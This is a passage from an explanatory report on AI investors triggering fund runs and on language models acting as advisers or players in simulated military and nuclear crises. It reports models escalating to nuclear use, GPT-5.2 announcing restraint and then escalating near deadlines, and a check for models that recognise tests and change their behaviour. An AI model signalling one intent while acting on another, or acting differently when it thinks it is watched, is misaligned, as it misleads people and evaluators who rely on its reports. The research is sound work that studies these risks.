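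A run may be slower when investors don't immediately act on their worries. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which had 14 leading models trade in a simulated market, found that the models traded closely in line with their forecasts, whereas ordinary investors' forecasts are often only weakly related to what they hold. A person who worries about a fund may do nothing for weeks, while an agent with the same worry could redeem at once. The paper leaves open how markets that mix people and AI would behave.

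### Making people pay for leaving

Redemption fees address the incentive to leave before others. Suppose the fund in the game charges redeemers the full cost of the hurried sales. A redeemer then gets 1/1.25 = 0.80, while at θ = 0.6 an investor who stays gets 1.20 however many others leave, so the language models would have no reason to disagree. Q-learning investors facing default risk might still leave. In the example with θ = 0.8, redeeming would look better to them after seven defaults in a row, compared with five without the fee. Seven in a row is 25 times less likely than five, but it could still happen in a long training run.

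Many funds already do something similar through swing pricing, which adjusts the share price so that investors who trade bear the cost of their trades. *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-end Mutual Funds* found that swing pricing removed the advantage of leaving first in UK corporate bond funds and significantly reduced redemptions during stress.

*Can Redemption Fees Prevent Runs on Funds?* (Huang and Keister, 2025) shows that if a fund charges a fee only in a crisis, investors may rush to redeem before it applies. A fee that applies whenever current redemptions pass a threshold, even in normal times, can prevent runs. Huang and Keister conclude that the rules the United States adopted in 2023 for money market funds leave those funds exposed to runs in some conditions and set fees too high in others.

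In *Redemption fees and gates in the lab*, Kiss, Rosa García and Voellmy (2025) tested fees on people, as well as gates, which suspend withdrawals when they become excessive. Fees reduced runs slightly and only after some time, while gates did not reduce them. This is a reason for caution about another of Anand and colleagues' proposals, the wider use of trading halts. A halt would give people time to step in, but an agent that can predict it has a reason to leave before it starts.

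None of these studies tested fees or gates on AI investors. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Kazinnik called this a subject for future research and said the two kinds of AI would probably react differently to swing pricing.

### Cash buffers and early commitments

A fund can also hold more cash so that it has to sell fewer assets in a hurry. If the cash cut the extra assets it must sell from 25 to 5 percent, the range of θ with two equilibria would shrink from 0.50–0.76 to 0.50–0.54. Language models with private signals redeemed less when hurried sales cost less, as the theory predicts. But Q-learning investors with precise signals and default risk redeemed at almost every value of θ regardless of the cost, so more cash would do little to stop them from redeeming. Assets that keep more of their value in a default might help more, judging by the test in which a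 default returned 0.75.

Fu and colleagues let depositors commit to staying. When depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before leaving, the failure rate fell from 77 to 26 percent. Paying depositors to commit lowered it only to 46 percent, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Early commitments seemed to matter most. Across all the games, 82 percent of those in which participants committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds succeeded, compared with 37 percent of those in which they committed 10 percent or less. With one of the GPT models, however, the bank always failed even when depositors could form coalitions.

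### Stress tests with AI investors

Economists at official institutions have begun to warn about such runs. Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* (2025) reports that in July 2025 two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, wrote that AI-powered retail investing could fuel herd behaviour and liquidity crises. Anand and colleagues, who say they do not speak for the European Central Bank, want regulators to collect data on the kinds of AI that investors use and how developers trained them. They argue that stress tests will miss the differences between AI systems without this data.

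Kazinnik also called for updated stress tests. A test could run the same fund with Q-learning investors, several language models, and mixtures that include people. It should include both small and large groups and cover long periods with occasional defaults, since the Q-learning investors looked safe at first. Supervisors would also need to vary the wording of the instructions, because replacing "redeem" with "Action A" changed how many investors left.

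## AI advisers and players in crisis wargames

In a crisis between two armed states, each side acts on what it expects the other to do. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to take a step by making the likely consequences too harmful, so it depends on the opponent predicting the response. A 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan lists three requirements: a rational opponent, the means to carry out the threat, and a credible signal of the intention to do so. Deterrence often fails even between people, because an opponent can be rational by standards that the other side does not share.

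### How the forecast goes wrong

Suppose State A is thinking of sending ships into waters that State B also claims. If B lets them pass, A gains 2. If B fires on them, A loses 8. If A thinks that B will fire with probability *q*, its expected payoff from sending the ships is

2(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 2 − 10*q*,

so A holds back only if it puts *q* above 0.2.

Suppose B hands the decision to an AI system that fires more often than its officers did. The officers fired in one such case in ten, so A expects a payoff of 2 − 1 = 1 and sends the ships. If the system fires in six cases out of ten, A's true expected payoff is 2 − 6 = −4. A would have kept its ships at home if it had known this, and B may now have a fight it was hoping to prevent.

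A fast system can do the same damage even if it is no more aggressive than the officers. Suppose the officers always warn before they fire, and A can then turn back for a payoff of −1. If A thinks B is equally likely to stand firm or give way, A's expected payoff from sending the ships is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If a system stands firm just as often but fires before the ships can turn back, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3. A would hold back if it knew this, so a fast system that the other side understands might deter better than officers do.

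These examples suggest that the calculation is the same as before, but A has lost its basis for estimating *q*. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* makes a broader claim, that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply once machines are involved.

### A one-ship blockade

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explored the problem with a wargame, an exercise in which players make the decisions in an imagined conflict. China, the United States and America's allies had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems in East Asia. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the main moves were these:

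1. Japan and the United States held a joint exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
2. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
3. China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an unmanned cargo ship sank.
4. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces. China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
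5. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew, and declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but these moves show more clearly that neither side could tell what the other's steps meant. If the one-ship blockade was a warning, the Americans missed it. China may have thought attacking unmanned craft was fairly safe because nobody would die, but the response killed a submarine crew.

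Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into the field, while China mostly left decisions to machines and sent people. RAND considers the first arrangement less likely to lead to escalation, because people can intervene and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, though automatic missile defences did not stop China from trying a blockade.

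The exercise was exploratory, and other players might have made different choices. Neither China nor the United States had yet deployed such systems on a large scale, so the machines' behavior in the game could only be based on what people at the time assumed they would do.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models are long out of date and the results are now of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

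Each team advised the American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the team chose how to respond to a crowd of Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon, which misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, the team planned its next response. Teams had 21 possible actions over the two moves. A model simulated a whole team by writing out its discussion, in 80 games for each configuration. The experts and the models never played against each other.

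| Team | Actions with no significant difference from experts | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a restrained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

The researchers describe considerable overall agreement between models and experts. But there were only 48 expert teams, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that models and experts made the same choices. The newer models also matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did.

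The last column is the most relevant to deterrence. Expert teams that began with restraint were much less likely to be aggressive later, so their first move helped predict their second. GPT-4o was usually aggressive in the second move whatever it had done in the first. The experts' figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 50 to 78 percent. Still, a rival who interpreted GPT-4o's early restraint like a human team's would probably have underestimated the risk of later aggression.

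Other clues that help people predict one another did not help predict the models either. Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change any model's choices. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion.

Changes to the prompt affected the advice. Adding the president's priorities made GPT-3.5 choose to fire on the Chinese vessels more often, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation. This may be because protecting American lives came first on the list. Having GPT-4o write a longer discussion made its choices more aggressive than the experts'.

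### Forecasts that failed at the deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through a crisis, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intended action of its own, and then chose its actual one. Both sides acted at the same time.

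The models chose from 30 written options. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. The models did not see the scores. Only the last two columns of the table include games between copies of the same model. Forecast errors are in points on Payne's scale and come from games without a deadline.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Actions that matched announcements | Average forecast error |
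|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72–75% | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 72–75% | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 149 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signaled restraint and acted with restraint. Its opponents learned they could safely escalate, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, the median of its highest escalation step in each game rose from 175 to 900, and opponents who relied on its reputation for restraint misjudged it.

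In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had recently failed to carry out a nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which scores 850, and won. Claude's forecast was 600 points too low, an error about seven times its average in games without a deadline.

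In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini predicted a maximum conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen step with a more extreme one, and here it turned the strikes into all-out war. In a third game, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident also turned into all-out war. Gemini's forecast in that game was therefore better than the outcome suggests. Gemini was the only model that ever chose all-out war deliberately.

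Threats were poor deterrents in these games. After one side took a step at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, finished their game in seven turns. Payne concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict, but these two pairs played different scenarios, and each pair played only once.

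The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive step generally took territory from the other, in proportion to the gap between the two steps. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. No humans played, so the errors show how models misjudge other models, and an experienced diplomat might or might not have foreseen GPT-5.2's change.

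### Scoring models by total welfare

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on shorter problems. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each structured as a two-player game. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster, while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy them faster, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them.

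A choice counted as socially beneficial if it led to the highest total payoff for the two players. The models made such choices in 61 percent of cases.

| Game | Scenarios | Socially beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Simple coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

Averages for individual models ranged from 33 percent for Qwen3 30B to 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. They also depended on how the researchers presented the problem. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially beneficial choices by 10.6 percentage points. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, models chose the selfish equilibrium 91 percent of the time. In the simple coordination games, shuffling the order of the options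 lowered scores by 10.5 points, which suggests that some models relied on position. A rival who had watched a model respond to stories could therefore be badly wrong about how it would respond to a table of numbers.

The benchmark measures choices against a standard of welfare, not against what the other player expected. A model that defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma scores zero, even though anyone who knows its record could predict its choices. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 percent of these scenarios, but a rival that expected it to defect might still build more weapons, and both would lose the benefit of an arms limit. The main results also pair each model with itself, which hides most mismatches. Scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other.

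### Crises with nothing at stake

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models are weak evidence about real crises. In their view, the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement under pressure, including professional habits that players may never put into words. Models have instead learned from published strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. They have also learned from official statements, which overstate a government's willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it to seem willing. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

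More realistic scenarios may help. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay agrees that abstract simulations offer limited insight, and describes running detailed ones hundreds of times using a model supplied with military doctrine and past cases. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, well before their national survival was in question, and usually in a limited way. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people. This agreement is encouraging, although the simulations drew on insights from human exercises.

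League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, accept that games between models reveal more about models than about people, but argue that the models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake because governments will probably use them as advisers. They also question whether training data explains the escalation. In their own game, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when they gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list as Payne's did, so they cannot say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out.

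The objection is convincing for human leaders but weaker as a reason to ignore what models do. People in a wargame know that nobody will die, and a real crisis would feel very different to them, but it would reach an AI adviser as text, much as a simulated one does. Cobben and colleagues looked for models that recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and found signs of this in only 0.34 percent of the reasoning they checked. Their method can detect such recognition only when it appears in the model's written reasoning. League and Dawson's result is a bigger problem for predicting an adviser's behaviour. If a single stated goal can make the difference between a way out of the crisis and a nuclear exchange, a wargame with one set of instructions is a poor guide to what the same model would recommend under different instructions.

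### Leaving escalation to people

The most obvious safeguard is to require a human decision before any step that could escalate a conflict. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons in any case. It argues that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines are more dangerous because they could make people more likely to go to war.

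In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States kept people in charge and escalated less, but China decided when the conflict would get worse. The result gives some support to human control, but a government that expects to lose the initiative has a reason to drop that safeguard. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study of wargames with 580 players, found that vulnerability to cyberattack also encouraged players to delegate decisions in advance or automate them.

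Human approval also does little good if the person cannot judge the advice. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that people who don't understand the basis for a machine's recommendation can only follow it. In missile defence there may be no time for approval, so people can at most supervise and step in. Requiring approval seems more practical for attacks, where a short delay is less likely to be fatal.

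### Agreed signals and hotlines

Two governments could also tell each other which of their systems are automatic and what will set them off. In the example of the disputed waters, this would have given State A the information it lacked. None of these studies tested a hotline between governments, but Cobben and colleagues tried something similar. One arrangement they added to their scenarios, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player, raised the share of socially beneficial choices by 31 percentage points.

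Messages between the players helped less, and in Chicken they made the outcome worse. Crashes rose from 6 to 26 percent when players could exchange non-binding messages, and to 38 percent with contracts, because models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight. If both sides promise to swerve, both may therefore go straight and crash. GPT-5.2's announcements of restraint had a similar effect on its opponents. An agreed signal for this kind of crisis needs to specify who gives way, because a general assurance of peaceful intent leaves that open.

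The signal must also arrive in time. By Payne's description of the turn order, each side received the other's announcement only after both had acted, so announcements could build a reputation but not serve as warnings. The opponent could not tell an accidental escalation from a deliberate one. A hotline would let a government explain the accident, provided its earlier messages had been reliable. Gemini, which did what it had announced only half the time, would have struggled to convince anyone. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation, which is a good reason to have a person at each end of the hotline.

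### Testing advisers with experts

Lamparth and colleagues urge policymakers to be cautious about following a model's strategic advice or letting it act alone, and call for rigorous testing first. Their study is a starting point for that testing because it put experts and models through the same crisis. League and Dawson also propose comparing models with human players, but only to find out whether models play like people, without assuming that the human choice is right. They warn that researchers who run one model a thousand times will measure its bias very precisely but won't be able to tell from those runs that it is a bias.

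A test of an AI adviser would have to vary the deadline, the stated goal and the wording of the problem. GPT-5.2 would have looked like a cautious adviser to anyone who tried it only in games without a deadline. Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught it a restraint that could give way under pressure, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

Comparing how often experts and models choose each action does not show whether a rival could predict the model's choice. To measure that, experts could play the opposing state and forecast the adviser's recommendation each turn, as Payne's models forecast one another. The testers should report forecast errors near a deadline separately, because a whole-game average could hide a miss as large as Claude's.
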